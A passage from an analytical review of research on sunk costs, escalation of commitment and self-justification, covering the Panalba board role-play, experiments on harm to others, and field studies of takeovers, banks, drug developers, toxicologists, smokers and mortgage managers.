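| Resolved to represent stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Resolved to consider everyone affected | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Included representatives of other groups | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Of the 116 boards with the broader role, 22% fought the ban, but only about a fifth recalled the drug. Boards given no instruction about their role behaved almost exactly like those told to serve stockholders, although 76% of the 268 participants Armstrong asked beforehand had said that as managers they would consider all the groups affected.

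Showing boards the figures on harm did not by itself make them less likely to fight the ban. Among boards with no stated role, 24 saw the losses to customers and employees as well as to stockholders, and 30 saw only the stockholders' losses. Those with the fuller figures were slightly more likely to fight the ban, though the difference could easily be chance. Armstrong reports that changing the role without supplying the figures did not work either. People seem to have needed both a reason to count the customers' losses and clear figures for them.

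### Whether the players changed their beliefs

Armstrong writes that the players often seemed troubled by their decisions, and that some coped by misinterpreting the information so that the harm looked smaller. Dissonance theory would predict this of people who resort to denial, and such a misreading could change a decision. On Armstrong's figures, a board that counts each dollar lost by customers or employees as equal to 60 cents lost by its stockholders would do best to choose a recall. If it persuaded itself that the harm to customers was a fifth lower than the table shows, fighting the ban would look like the best choice.

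But the remark is only an observer's impression. Armstrong did not count the players who misread the information or ask anyone to estimate the deaths before and after deciding. A player trying to win an argument also has a reason to make the harm sound small, whether or not he believes it is. Other players said they were just following their role, an excuse that does not change a person's estimate of the danger.

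The boards that saw the full figures provide somewhat better evidence, and it points the other way. If boards fought the ban mainly because they underestimated the harm, a table putting the harm at $33.8 million should have made them less likely to fight it. No such effect appeared, though with only 54 boards, a modest one could have gone unnoticed. The result resembles Arkes and Hutzel's finding that people kept spending even when a precise figure left little room for optimism. Boards could also have fought the ban without misreading anything, because on the same figures, fighting is the best choice for any board that counts a dollar of other people's losses as less than about 48 cents.

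### What the Panalba study leaves open

Every board in Armstrong's study read that Panalba had been on the market for over 13 years, and none was given a product in which the company had invested less. The study therefore cannot show whether sunk costs made anyone persist.

The players had not launched the drug either. One played the vice chairman, who had been president when Panalba went on sale and still thought it was a good product. A study of self-justification would need to explain that belief, but Armstrong supplied it in the role's instructions. Two other members also began in favour: a director with 20,000 shares, who thought that 13 years of prescriptions showed the drug must have some value, and a doctor who had prescribed it for years and seen nothing wrong. The president's instructions included a lawyer's plan to have a friendly judge block the FDA and a lobbyist's plan to apply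 political pressure.

These instructions probably made boards more likely to fight the ban, but they did not determine the decision. The boards that had resolved to consider everyone affected had the same seven members with the same opening views, and only 23% of those boards fought the ban.

The players' idea of a director's duty may explain the whole result. Armstrong compares the result to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many people followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. A director who thinks the job is to protect stockholders can judge the deaths accurately, regret them, and still vote to fight the ban. A successor with the same idea of the job would vote the same way, so this explanation doesn't depend on sunk costs or a changed belief.

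The players also had to accept facts that the real company disputed. Upjohn fought the ban, lost, and withdrew Panalba from the American market in 1970. Armstrong (1980), in *The Case of the Detrimental Drug*, prints a reply in which Upjohn maintained that the FDA had been wrong and that about thirty countries, including Britain and Canada, approved the drug. Upjohn was still selling the drug abroad, so the reply is weak evidence of what its directors privately believed. But if they did doubt the evidence of harm, they faced a different decision from the players.

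The same article reports an attempt to put the question to people with board experience. *Directors & Boards*, a magazine for company directors, printed the case, renaming the drug Wondola and the company International Drug Corporation. It asked readers what they would do as chairman and whether fighting the ban was socially responsible. Few replied, and the article prints individual letters instead of totals. Of the four writers who chose a response, two would recall the drug, one would stop making it but let doctors order the remaining stock, and one would keep selling it until the ban took effect.

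None of the four would fight the ban, but so few volunteers are weak evidence about directors in general, and their reasons are more useful than their choices. Dennis Livadas, an attorney and the one writer who would keep selling, argued that directors should look after profits and leave the government to protect the public. Edward Shaw, a planner at a cancer centre, chose a recall but thought the decision would be harder if the company depended on Wondola for all its income, or if patients had no substitute. The sealant company has no other assets, so it is closer to Shaw's harder case than to Armstrong's.

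### Whether failing investments lead to misconduct

Street, Robertson and Geiger (1997), in *Ethical decision making*, proposed that people in an escalation situation become more willing to act unethically, but the paper is theoretical and includes no experiment.

In a study published in 2006, Street and a co-author had 155 undergraduate business students complete an investment task on a computer. Students in an escalation situation were more likely to choose the unethical option, as were students who tended to think that outside forces control what happens to them. Gender and Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others, had no detectable effect. According to *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019), the unethical option was insider trading, and participants were more likely to choose it when past investments had earned poor returns.

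The students may have been trying to rescue a commitment, but poor returns give anyone more reason to use an illegal tip, even a new manager with no earlier decision to defend. Insider trading also harms people whom the trader never sees. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, point out that studies of this kind did not tell participants how their decisions would affect others, or compare an unethical way of continuing with a harmless one. A student who cheats may also know that it is wrong, so the result does not show whether the students sincerely believed their conduct was acceptable.

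Two related studies have similar limits. Armstrong, Williams and Barrett (2004), in *The Impact of Banality, Risky Shift and Escalating Commitment*, looked for a connection between escalation and companies' ethical violations. They used tenure with the firm and the change in revenue at declining firms as indicators of escalation, and found only small correlations. Hamzagic and Krettenauer, in *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect*, describe a 2011 study by Jensen and colleagues in which people who had invested more in a project concealed more information that could undermine it. If anything, this supports the idea that committed managers hide bad news, which they could do while believing it.

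### Sunk costs when continuing hurts someone

A few experiments vary how much has already been invested in a project that harms other people or animals. In an experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 391 people imagined that they were developing a cure for a disease and that another company had already found a better drug. Finishing the work would mean killing 100 more laboratory monkeys or, in a harmless version, cutting down 100 more farmed pine trees. Some participants read that they had already used 900 of the monkeys or trees, and others that they had not yet started. Another 518 people similarly decided whether to finish an unnecessary highway, which required bulldozing either people's homes or government land.

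Past costs made people more willing to continue in every version. The effect was 0.68 standard deviations for the monkeys versus 0.26 for the trees, and 0.83 for the homes versus 0.36 for the government land. In another experiment with 683 people, past costs also made killing the remaining monkeys or demolishing the remaining homes seem more morally acceptable, by about a third of a standard deviation.

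The amount of harm still to come was the same whether or not participants had started, which avoids one problem with Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment. But a cure that needs 1,000 monkeys may sound more important than one that needs 100. Meyers and colleagues also excluded about a third of the people they recruited because those people failed questions about the story.

The change in moral judgement is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that people reduce dissonance over harm to others. But it is not a change in risk perception, because everyone knew how many monkeys would die.

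In these stories the earlier actions had themselves caused harm, so participants may have been justifying those killings or demolitions rather than an investment of money. To separate the two, Hamzagic and colleagues asked people how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to continue with everyday plans such as watching a film with a young niece and nephew. The tickets had cost either $50 or nothing, and the film turned out to be either boring or terrifying for one of the children.

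In their first experiment, with 130 people, having already spent money made people more likely to continue only when continuing would hurt nobody. A second experiment of the same size did not reproduce this difference. In a third, with 181 people, past spending raised the ratings by 9.8 points when continuing was harmless and by 4.3 points when it hurt someone. Hamzagic and Krettenauer found nearly the same result with 310 people. The sunk-cost effect fell from 9.4 points to 4.3 when the plan was dishonest or unfair, such as breaking a promise to a friend.

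Both papers conclude that moral concerns weaken the sunk-cost effect without removing it. But people were much less willing to continue with the dishonest or unfair plans, giving them an average rating of 21 compared with 46 for the others, and having spent money raised the ratings by about the same proportion, 23%, in both cases. The safer reading is that a moral objection makes people much less likely to continue, while money already spent still makes them somewhat more likely to.

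### The missing experiment

There is very little evidence on harm to others, and none of it shows that investing in a profitable hazard makes people think it safer. The Panalba boards had a profitable and deadly product, but Armstrong did not vary what they had already invested in it. Street's students had poor investments with no visible victims. The later experiments vary past investment and harm together, but their participants were finishing a useless project or sitting through a bad film, and did not have to judge how dangerous anything was.

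An experiment could test this directly by having participants run a small business in which every sale earned them money and took some away from a charity. Half, chosen at random, would pay for their equipment out of earlier earnings, and the rest would get it free. Within each half, some would pick their product and others would inherit it from a previous player. From then on, everyone would earn the same from each sale.

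All of them would then read the same unclear test results about how much each sale cost the charity. Before deciding whether to continue, they would privately estimate the amount, with a bonus for accuracy so that exaggerating would cost them money. Newcomers with no business would also read the results and make an estimate.

If sunk costs lead people to see less harm, those who paid for their equipment should give lower estimates of harm than those who got it free. If the cause is self-justification, the estimates should be lowest among those who both paid and chose the product. If a current stake is enough to lower the estimates, all the owners should give equally low ones, below those of the newcomers. And if people sell simply because it is profitable, the owners should estimate the harm as accurately as the newcomers but keep selling.

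An experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. The five groups would therefore need about 2,000 people, roughly half as many as the tuition-fee replication.

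## Field data on firms, banks and teams

Nobody has run an experiment like that inside a company, but researchers have looked for escalation in the records of firms, banks and sports teams. The people in these records had careers and real money at stake, unlike students responding to a hypothetical scenario about a plane. However, nobody assigned their investments at random, so a company that paid more for a business may keep it longer either because of the money it spent or because it had good reasons to pay more.

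Even random prices would not solve this problem. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) gives the example of shops that sell the same product at randomly set prices. If one shop charges $50 and another $100, only people who really want the product will pay $100. They will probably use it more than the average $50 buyer, even if the price they paid has no effect on how much they use it. Arkes and Blumer avoided this in their theatre experiment by giving discounts only to people who had already come to buy a season ticket.

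Researchers have studied sunk costs in professional basketball because anyone can check how well a player performs. National Basketball Association teams choose new players in turn in an annual draft, and a team that chooses early pays a higher salary and gives up the chance to take other players. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, therefore used draft order as a measure of sunk cost. Among players who performed equally well, those drafted one place earlier played about 23 more minutes in their second season and 14 more in their fifth. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, suspected that teams were sensibly using what they knew about players' talent, and expected the effect to vanish with better controls. In a new sample of 229 players, the effect was about half as large and disappeared after the third season.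 Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, compared players just above and below the line between the first and second rounds, where guaranteed contracts end, and found that first-round players got no extra time. They tested only for a jump at that line, so they could have missed a gradual effect of draft order. Other researchers used salaries instead and found that the better paid of two equally good players got slightly more time, according to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019). If sunk costs affect coaches at all, the effect seems to be small.

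### A purchase price that changed by chance

Guenzel found a better test in company takeovers. When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares rather than their dollar value. Suppose a buyer agrees to hand over 2 million shares when they trade at $50, a price of $100 million. The deal takes about three months to complete. During that time, a rise in the whole stock market lifts the buyer's shares to $54, so the buyer ends up paying $108 million. Nobody knew about the extra $8 million at signing, so it cannot reflect how much the buyer wanted the business.

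The buyer's shares might also rise because investors like the deal, which would be a sign of its quality. Guenzel therefore counted only the change expected from the overall market's movement, based on how closely the buyer's industry usually follows the market, and subtracted the market's normal growth. He then tested whether buyers whose costs had risen were slower to sell the business or spin it off.

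His main sample contains 279 acquisitions that the buyer later divested completely, and he matched each with a similar one that the buyer had kept. He compared deals made in the same year. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance cost changes, a difference of about 1.3% of the buyer's market value, lowered the rate of divestiture by 8% to 9%. If buyers would normally divest 100 of 1,000 such businesses in a year, they would divest about 91 or 92 after an increase of this size. By comparison, financial distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate by nearly 50%.

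A rising market could affect later decisions in other ways, perhaps by making the buyer more ambitious. If so, market movements just after the deal closed should matter too. Guenzel found that movements in the three months after closing, when the price could no longer change, had no effect. He also found no effect in about 90 acquisitions where the contract had fixed the price in dollars, so that a rising market only meant handing over fewer shares. These placebo tests are the most convincing part of the study.

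Guenzel acknowledges that a higher price may have changed something practical about the buyer or the business, but his results held when he controlled for the buyer's debt, performance and access to finance. Withdrawals after signing could also bias the results. If doubtful buyers withdrew whenever the price rose, those who remained would be keener on average, and the selection problem would return. But only about 10% of deals paid in shares collapse, and they rarely do so after the market has risen. Removing the deals most likely to collapse made little difference.

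The buyer gives up the same 2 million shares, and so the same fraction of itself, whatever the market does. A rising market has probably made the acquired business more valuable as well. A manager therefore has even less reason than usual to let the extra $8 million affect a later decision, which makes the result hard to explain without psychology. However, a higher purchase price may mean a larger reported loss when the company sells, and an executive might want to avoid that embarrassment.

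The delays were usually short. Guenzel estimates that when chance had made an acquisition more expensive, the buyer held on to it for an extra 87 days on average, with a median of 38. During that time, buyers' shares underperformed their industry by 3.9%, which may mean that waiting was costly. But he warns that a falling share price could itself have prompted the sale, and that a company cannot sell until it agrees terms with someone. He also lacks the detailed cash-flow data needed to calculate what the delays cost.

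The few weeks or months that Guenzel measured are the effect of changing a purchase price by less than a tenth, so they are not directly comparable to the years in which DuPont went on using PFOA. Having sunk the whole $100 million could have a much larger effect, but his method cannot show how much larger.

### Replacing the person who decided

Chief executives say in surveys that they make takeover decisions largely on their own, so Guenzel also examined whether the effect depended on who was in charge. In 57% of the divested acquisitions, the chief executive who made the deal left before the divestiture. The same rise in cost lowered the rate of divestiture by 13% while that chief executive was in office and by 7% under a successor. The effect shrank by 30% to 50%, depending on the statistical model.

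Michael Weisbach reported in 1995 that companies are more likely to divest an acquisition after the chief executive who made it leaves. But a board may replace its chief executive because it wants to change course, and the new one may have different information. Guenzel's comparison is less open to this objection because it measures how strongly a chance change in price affects the decision to divest. A board's wish for a new strategy would not explain why this effect is weaker after the chief executive leaves.

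Self-justification could explain the difference, but so could an executive's concern for her reputation. If executives were mainly protecting their careers, the effect should be strongest among the youngest, who have the most career left, but Guenzel found no sign of that. The effect was stronger at small companies, at 16% for the smallest quarter of buyers and 8% for the largest, and he suggests that less sophisticated executives make the mistake more often. Age and company size are only rough measures of career concerns and sophistication. An executive near retirement may still care a great deal about her reputation, and a large company has more people who can question the boss's acquisitions.

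About half of the effect also seems to persist after the chief executive leaves, though the estimate for successors is imprecise. Simple self-justification does not predict this, because the successor did not make the deal. But some successors may have worked on it in a more junior role, and many of the same directors may still have been on the board.

Banks offer another way to study successors, because someone there has to decide when to admit that a borrower will not repay. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They predicted that banks would become less committed to problem loans after senior managers left, and departures did predict both the money set aside for loan losses and the write-off of bad loans. Losses did not predict departures, which counts against the explanation that banks were firing executives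 whose loans had failed.

Camerer and Weber argue that the results could also come from different opinions about the loans. An executive who approved a loan presumably thought the borrower was sound, and may be slower to decide otherwise than a newcomer who never held that opinion. They make the same objection to a 1993 study in which entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more than those who had bought theirs. Guenzel similarly questions a 2011 finding by Jin and Scherbina that mutual fund managers are less reluctant to sell losing investments they have inherited. The same possibility arose in the valve experiment.

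New executives also have a selfish reason to write off bad loans quickly. Losses they admit in their first months count against their predecessors and make later results look better. A successor who inherits a profitable but dangerous product has the opposite incentive, because the bad results from withdrawing it would count against her. Evidence that successors clean up losing investments therefore gives little reason to expect them to stop selling such a product.

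Trying to prevent escalation can also make people reluctant to record higher risk. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied commercial lending at an organisation that had tried to reduce escalation. Monitoring loan officers more closely and transferring loans to someone else both reduced it. But some officers resisted giving a borrower a worse risk rating, apparently to avoid these measures, and then became more committed to that borrower.

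An officer who sincerely trusted the borrower might also have resisted, so the ratings do not show what these officers thought. But they do suggest that attaching consequences to a classification risks distorting it. If the sealant company sent every product classed as hazardous to outside reviewers, its managers might start describing scarred lungs as irritation, which would lower the recorded risk even if nobody's private estimate had changed.

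### Drug companies with little else to sell

Drug development is closer to the case of hazardous products, because a bad drug can harm the people who take it. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on patients between 1990 and 2002. Early-stage firms, which had little revenue and often no other drug in trials, were developing 96 of the drugs, and established companies were developing the other 139. A small Phase I trial mainly checks whether a drug is safe, Phase II also tests whether it works, and Phase III repeats the test on many more people.

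| | Early-stage firms | Established companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that went from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| Of the drugs that reached Phase II within two years: | | |
| went on to Phase III within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| won approval | 8.5% | 28.6% |

The early-stage firms went ahead with more of their drugs than established companies did, and those drugs did worse. Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for the explanation that these firms were choosing riskier drugs with larger potential payoffs. Their drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and the result held after allowing for market size. The few that reached the market also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year compared with $99.7 million for established companies' drugs.

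A low success rate alone does not prove that managers made a mistake. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, another comparison of biotech and established companies, emphasizes that firms choose which compounds to test, partly for commercial reasons. A firm that tests more of its weaker candidates will have more failures even if it judges them all correctly. Small firms may also have less to gain from stopping, because a firm with only one drug may have no other work for its scientists, whereas a large company can move them to a better drug.

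Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers of early-stage firms keep developing drugs for too long because they would lose their positions, or the value of their specialised knowledge, if the firm abandoned its only drug. Suppose a drug will be worth $200 million if its next trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. The trial costs $30 million, and the firm could sell the compound today for $10 million. Shareholders benefit from going ahead only if the chance of success is at least 20%. A manager who values keeping the firm going at an extra $20 million will go ahead even if the chance is only 10%.

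A manager who thinks every drug is twice as likely to succeed as it really is will also move weak drugs forward, even if she has no personal interest in doing so. Guedj and Scharfstein note that the term for private benefits in their model could stand for over-optimism instead. The trial records show which drugs went ahead, but not whether a manager knew the odds and wanted to keep her job or was fooling herself.

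Early-stage firms with more cash were also more likely to continue. Those with at least $30 million went ahead with 75.6% of their drugs after Phase I, and only one of the 31 that they took into Phase II went on to Phase III. Those with less cash went ahead only slightly more often than established companies. Guenzel's buyers showed a similar pattern, with a sunk-cost effect of about 13% among those with easy access to finance and 6% among those without it. Cash is not a sunk cost, but it lets managers continue without persuading new investors, which would help them whether they were self-interested, over-optimistic or defending an old decision.

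Recent research on pay more strongly supports self-interest as an explanation. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied drug companies that reward managers for meeting research goals, such as moving projects into the next phase of trials. The share of companies in their sample that did so rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. When companies introduced these rewards, managers took more drugs developed in-house into trials, including less promising ones. This did not happen with drugs licensed from others.

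With these bonuses, in-house drugs succeeded less often in Phase II, where Da Rin and colleagues think project teams have the most information that their superiors lack. In Phases I and III, the bonuses made no difference or helped. Self-justification could explain why managers favour drugs that their own company invented, but not why the gap in success between in-house and licensed drugs came mostly from companies that paid these bonuses. Companies chose whether to introduce the bonuses, so other differences between the companies may have contributed. A bonus could also have made managers more optimistic about their drugs, as theories that attribute denial to a present stake would predict.

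Funding may also affect how firms respond to bad news. Li, in *Agency Problem in Learning*, argues that biotech firms care about reaching the next payment from investors, while a large company bears the full cost of later failures. In Li's estimates, negative trial results increased the chance of dropping a drug by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more at large companies than at biotech firms. Self-interested managers who read the results accurately would produce this difference even if they had no attachment to past decisions.

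On balance, managers' interest in keeping their firms and projects alive explains the drug evidence better than self-justification does. None of these studies compares the person who chose a drug with a successor who has the same stake in it. A successor at a firm with only one drug would have much the same reason to continue.

The drug evidence is also more about ineffective drugs than dangerous ones. Guedj and Scharfstein measured how many tumours shrank, not how many patients the drugs injured. Some patients may have missed a better treatment by joining a trial of a weak drug, but the direct financial loss fell on the firm's investors. A manager who pushes ahead with a drug that probably does not work may behave differently with one that works and sells well but damages patients' hearts.

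### What the managers believed

Guenzel's study is the best field evidence that sunk costs affect companies, but his explanation does not require anyone to hold a false belief. In his model, a chief executive knows what the business is worth and finds it painful to sell something that cost a lot. If this pain is equivalent to losing 5% of the purchase price, a chief executive who paid $100 million will sell only for over $5 million more than the business is worth to her company. If she paid $108 million, she will sell only for over $5.4 million more. Guenzel mentions both dissonance and prospect theory as possible sources of the pain. A chief executive who had convinced herself that the business was doing well might hold on to it for just as long.

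The other records have the same limitation. A coach may know that an expensive player is poor and still play him to please the owner. A banker may expect a borrower to default but wait until after her promotion to write off the loan. Some investors recognise that sunk costs affect their decisions. Guenzel quotes a venture capitalist who told the researcher Isin Guler that "the more money that goes in, we are less likely to walk away". An investor who can describe this effect may still judge an investment's prospects accurately.

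A few field studies record judgements as well as actions. Camerer and Weber describe a 1988 study by Schoorman in which supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisor had hired them. Such ratings are more direct evidence of belief than a player's minutes on court. But a supervisor may rate an employee highly because she already thought well of him when she hired him, or because a poor rating would mean admitting a mistake. A sealant manager's written safety assessment would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

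## Surveys and personal conduct as evidence of what insiders believe

Researchers can also ask insiders what they think when no promotion or loan depends on the answer. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. One item stated that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with about half of those in universities and government.

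The researchers later put the same statement to toxicologists in Canada and Britain. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian society in 1993 and received 150 replies. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), they received 312 replies from the 857 members of the British society. Both surveys also included a more general statement that animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict people's. The table shows how many agreed.

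| | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer in animals means cancer in humans** | | | |
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| **Animals' reactions reliably predict humans'** | | | |
| Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree with the statement about cancer, but the gap was much smaller in Canada and Britain. Taken separately, the Canadian and British gaps could be due to chance, since no Canadian group had more than 60 people and only about 80 British academics replied. About two-thirds of the members in each of these countries did not reply.

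British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, but not when a test found cancer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the American survey, describes the same switch. General doubts about animal testing cannot explain it. People protecting a comfortable belief might well accept a method when it clears a chemical and question it when it does not.

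But toxicologists have a respectable scientific reason to treat cancer tests differently. Laboratories give animals very large doses, and 86% of all the British toxicologists agreed that such tests overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing, so they may have known more about this problem. British government toxicologists also trusted the cancer result less than animal tests in general, though they had no product to defend.

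Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, found larger gaps among people whose job is to protect workers. She interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists in and around New York, Cincinnati and two areas of North Carolina. She asked whether a substance that has been conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans. In industry, 27% agreed, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government. In industry, 80% also thought that carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, compared with 37% in government. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that there was no conclusive biological evidence either way.

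Lynn's industry specialists did not seem indifferent to harm, since 89% favoured a policy of reducing cancer risks even if it raised prices. Agreeing in an interview involves no sacrifice, but if they meant it, they had the concern for others that dissonance requires.

### Who takes the job

These gaps could exist even if working in industry had never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 300 newly qualified toxicologists include 120 who think cancer in animals means cancer in humans, and 180 who doubt it. If 22 of the believers and 78 of the doubters go into industry, 22% of industry toxicologists will agree with the statement, compared with 49% of the rest, which is almost exactly the American result.

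Selection of this kind seems to matter. In the British survey, academics were more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in workplace chemicals and medicines, but also in suntanning and alcohol. Each difference was more than 15 percentage points. A chemical company has little reason to care what its toxicologists think of suntanning, so that difference probably reflects who works in industry. For example, women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group, and women gave higher risk ratings for nearly every hazard.

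Politics may be another difference. In Lynn's sample, 63% of those who believed in thresholds had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, compared with about 30% of those who did not. Conservatives may be more willing to work in industry and also more sceptical of evidence that would justify regulation. Lynn found that the gaps between employers remained after she controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but none of these factors is a measure of what people thought before they took the job.

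*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company who, unlike most toxicologists, decide whether a company keeps selling a product. The managers saw less risk in chemicals than British toxicologists did as a whole, but their views were similar to those of toxicologists in industry and government. Only academic toxicologists differed. If having a stake in chemicals were the main influence, the managers should have seen less risk than government toxicologists did. However, a survey of so few managers from one company is only weak evidence that it was not the main influence.

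Researchers can't randomly assign people to employers, which would solve the problem of selection, but a takeover might come close. If the sealant company unexpectedly bought a paint manufacturer, the paint manufacturer's staff would depend on the sealant for their jobs without having chosen to work on it. Researchers who had asked them about the vapour before the takeover could ask again a year later, and compare any change with that among staff at a paint manufacturer that nobody bought. They would also have to trace people who left, because those most worried about the vapour might leave first. This would test whether a present stake changes beliefs, but not whether having launched the product does.

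### Smokers who quit and relapsed

None of the surveys of toxicologists described here followed the same people as they changed jobs, but researchers have followed smokers as they quit and relapsed. *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India* (Sidhu, Pednekar and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Fotuhi and colleagues that tested whether smokers' beliefs change with their behaviour. The study used the International Tobacco Control survey, which interviewed smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia three times between 2002 and 2004. About 2,700 of them smoked throughout, 169 had quit by the second interview and were still not smoking at the third, and 105 had quit by the second but relapsed by the third.

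At each interview, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two kinds of excuse for smoking. Some were about its benefits, such as that it helps people concentrate. Others played down the danger, such as that the medical evidence of harm is exaggerated.

| Average change in agreement | Benefits of smoking | Playing down the danger |
|---|---|---|
| On quitting, among those who stayed off cigarettes | −0.62 | −0.20 |
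| On quitting, among those who later relapsed | −0.56 | −0.18 |
| On relapsing | +0.43 | +0.10 |

People endorsed both kinds of excuse less when they quit. When they relapsed, their belief in the benefits mostly returned. They also played down the danger more, but this rise was too small to distinguish from chance. A repeat of the analysis with a later set of interviews showed a clear rise of about 0.2.

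Because the same people changed in both directions, fixed differences between smokers and non-smokers cannot explain the pattern. The study also found evidence of selection, since those who smoked throughout had agreed more with both kinds of excuse at the first interview, before anyone had quit. The gap between current and former smokers therefore has at least two sources, which a single round of interviews could not separate. The same is probably true of the gap between toxicologists in industry and those elsewhere.

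The larger changes, which were in views about the benefits of smoking, are less convincing evidence of dissonance. One of the statements about benefits was that smoking is an important part of the person's life, which is true of many smokers and stops being true when they quit. A cigarette may also really calm someone addicted to nicotine. The statements about danger are a better test, because smoking is equally harmful whether or not the person answering still smokes. Quitting changed people's views on these statements by only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

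Smokers may also have changed their minds first and quit as a result. The study found that people's beliefs after quitting did not predict who would relapse, and took this as evidence that behaviour changes belief, but this finding does not show what made them quit. Sidhu and colleagues tested this more directly with 1,112 Indian smokers, 78 of whom had quit by a second interview. Neither believing in the benefits of smoking nor playing down its danger at the first interview predicted who would quit. Those who quit then saw fewer benefits in smoking, but their average score for playing down the danger did not change significantly. These results are imprecise because so few smokers quit.

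People can also accept the general facts about a hazard but think their own case is less serious. In *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* (1991), a study of 186 people, smokers knew as much about the effects of smoking as others did. They rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than non-smokers rated theirs, but lower than the average Australian smoker's. A manager at a sealant company might similarly accept that solvent vapours damage lungs but think her company's product is one of the milder ones.

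The decline in excuses among smokers who quit suggests that the excuses mainly help people live with what they are doing now. If they mainly served to defend past choices, they should persist, because someone who quits after twenty years still has twenty years of smoking to justify. If managers are similar, they should see a hazard more clearly after they retire and sell their shares, as theories based on a present stake predict.

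Managers may differ from smokers, though. A smoker who deceives himself bears most of the harm, as does the worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model, but a manager whose product injures strangers does not. Managers are also paid rather than addicted. By 2002 the dangers of smoking were so well known that smokers had little room to deny them. The first evidence against a new product is usually much less clear, so managers might change their estimates by more than a fifth of a point.

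### What mortgage managers did with their own money

People can give a researcher the answer that suits their employer, so it helps to look at what they do when a mistake would hurt them personally. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) does this for managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. Securitisation helped to inflate American house prices, which doubled in twenty large metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. Many people later assumed that insiders had seen the crash coming.

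Cheng and colleagues took names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had public property records for 400 middle managers. They compared these managers with 400 equity analysts who worked for similar firms and also earned bonuses in the boom, but did not cover housebuilders. They also compared them with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialise in property. If the managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows sales and purchases per 100 homeowners.

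| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sold a home without replacing it** | | | |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| **Bought an extra home or a more expensive one** | | | |
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not sell early, and in 2005 they bought more homes than the analysts did. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and whether people already owned several homes, the difference was about 7 purchases per 100 homeowners, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the lawyers was about half as large and could be due to chance. Over the whole decade, the managers timed their purchases and sales significantly worse than the other groups did. Managers at firms whose shares collapsed in the crisis did particularly badly on their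 own homes.

The homes that the managers bought between 2000 and 2010 cost about $760,000 on average. Few people would spend that much just to look consistent, and a manager's employer would hardly notice if she kept her old house. A manager who privately expected prices to collapse could have kept selling mortgage securities at work and put off buying a home. Many managers bought homes instead, which is good evidence that they sincerely believed house prices would hold up.

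The managers may also have bought homes because their incomes had risen. Average income among managers who bought homes was 37% higher in the boom than in the years before it, compared with a 16% rise for analysts. But people who expected a crash in their own industry should have known that their bonuses would not last, and bought cautiously. Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes than other people did. In 2007–2009, the managers were also quick to sell the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to continue.

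Another check compared 78 managers with 136 analysts at the same 19 firms. The managers bought more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, but the difference in 2004–2005 was small and could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the managers were no more cautious than other well-paid people, not that they were unusually reckless.

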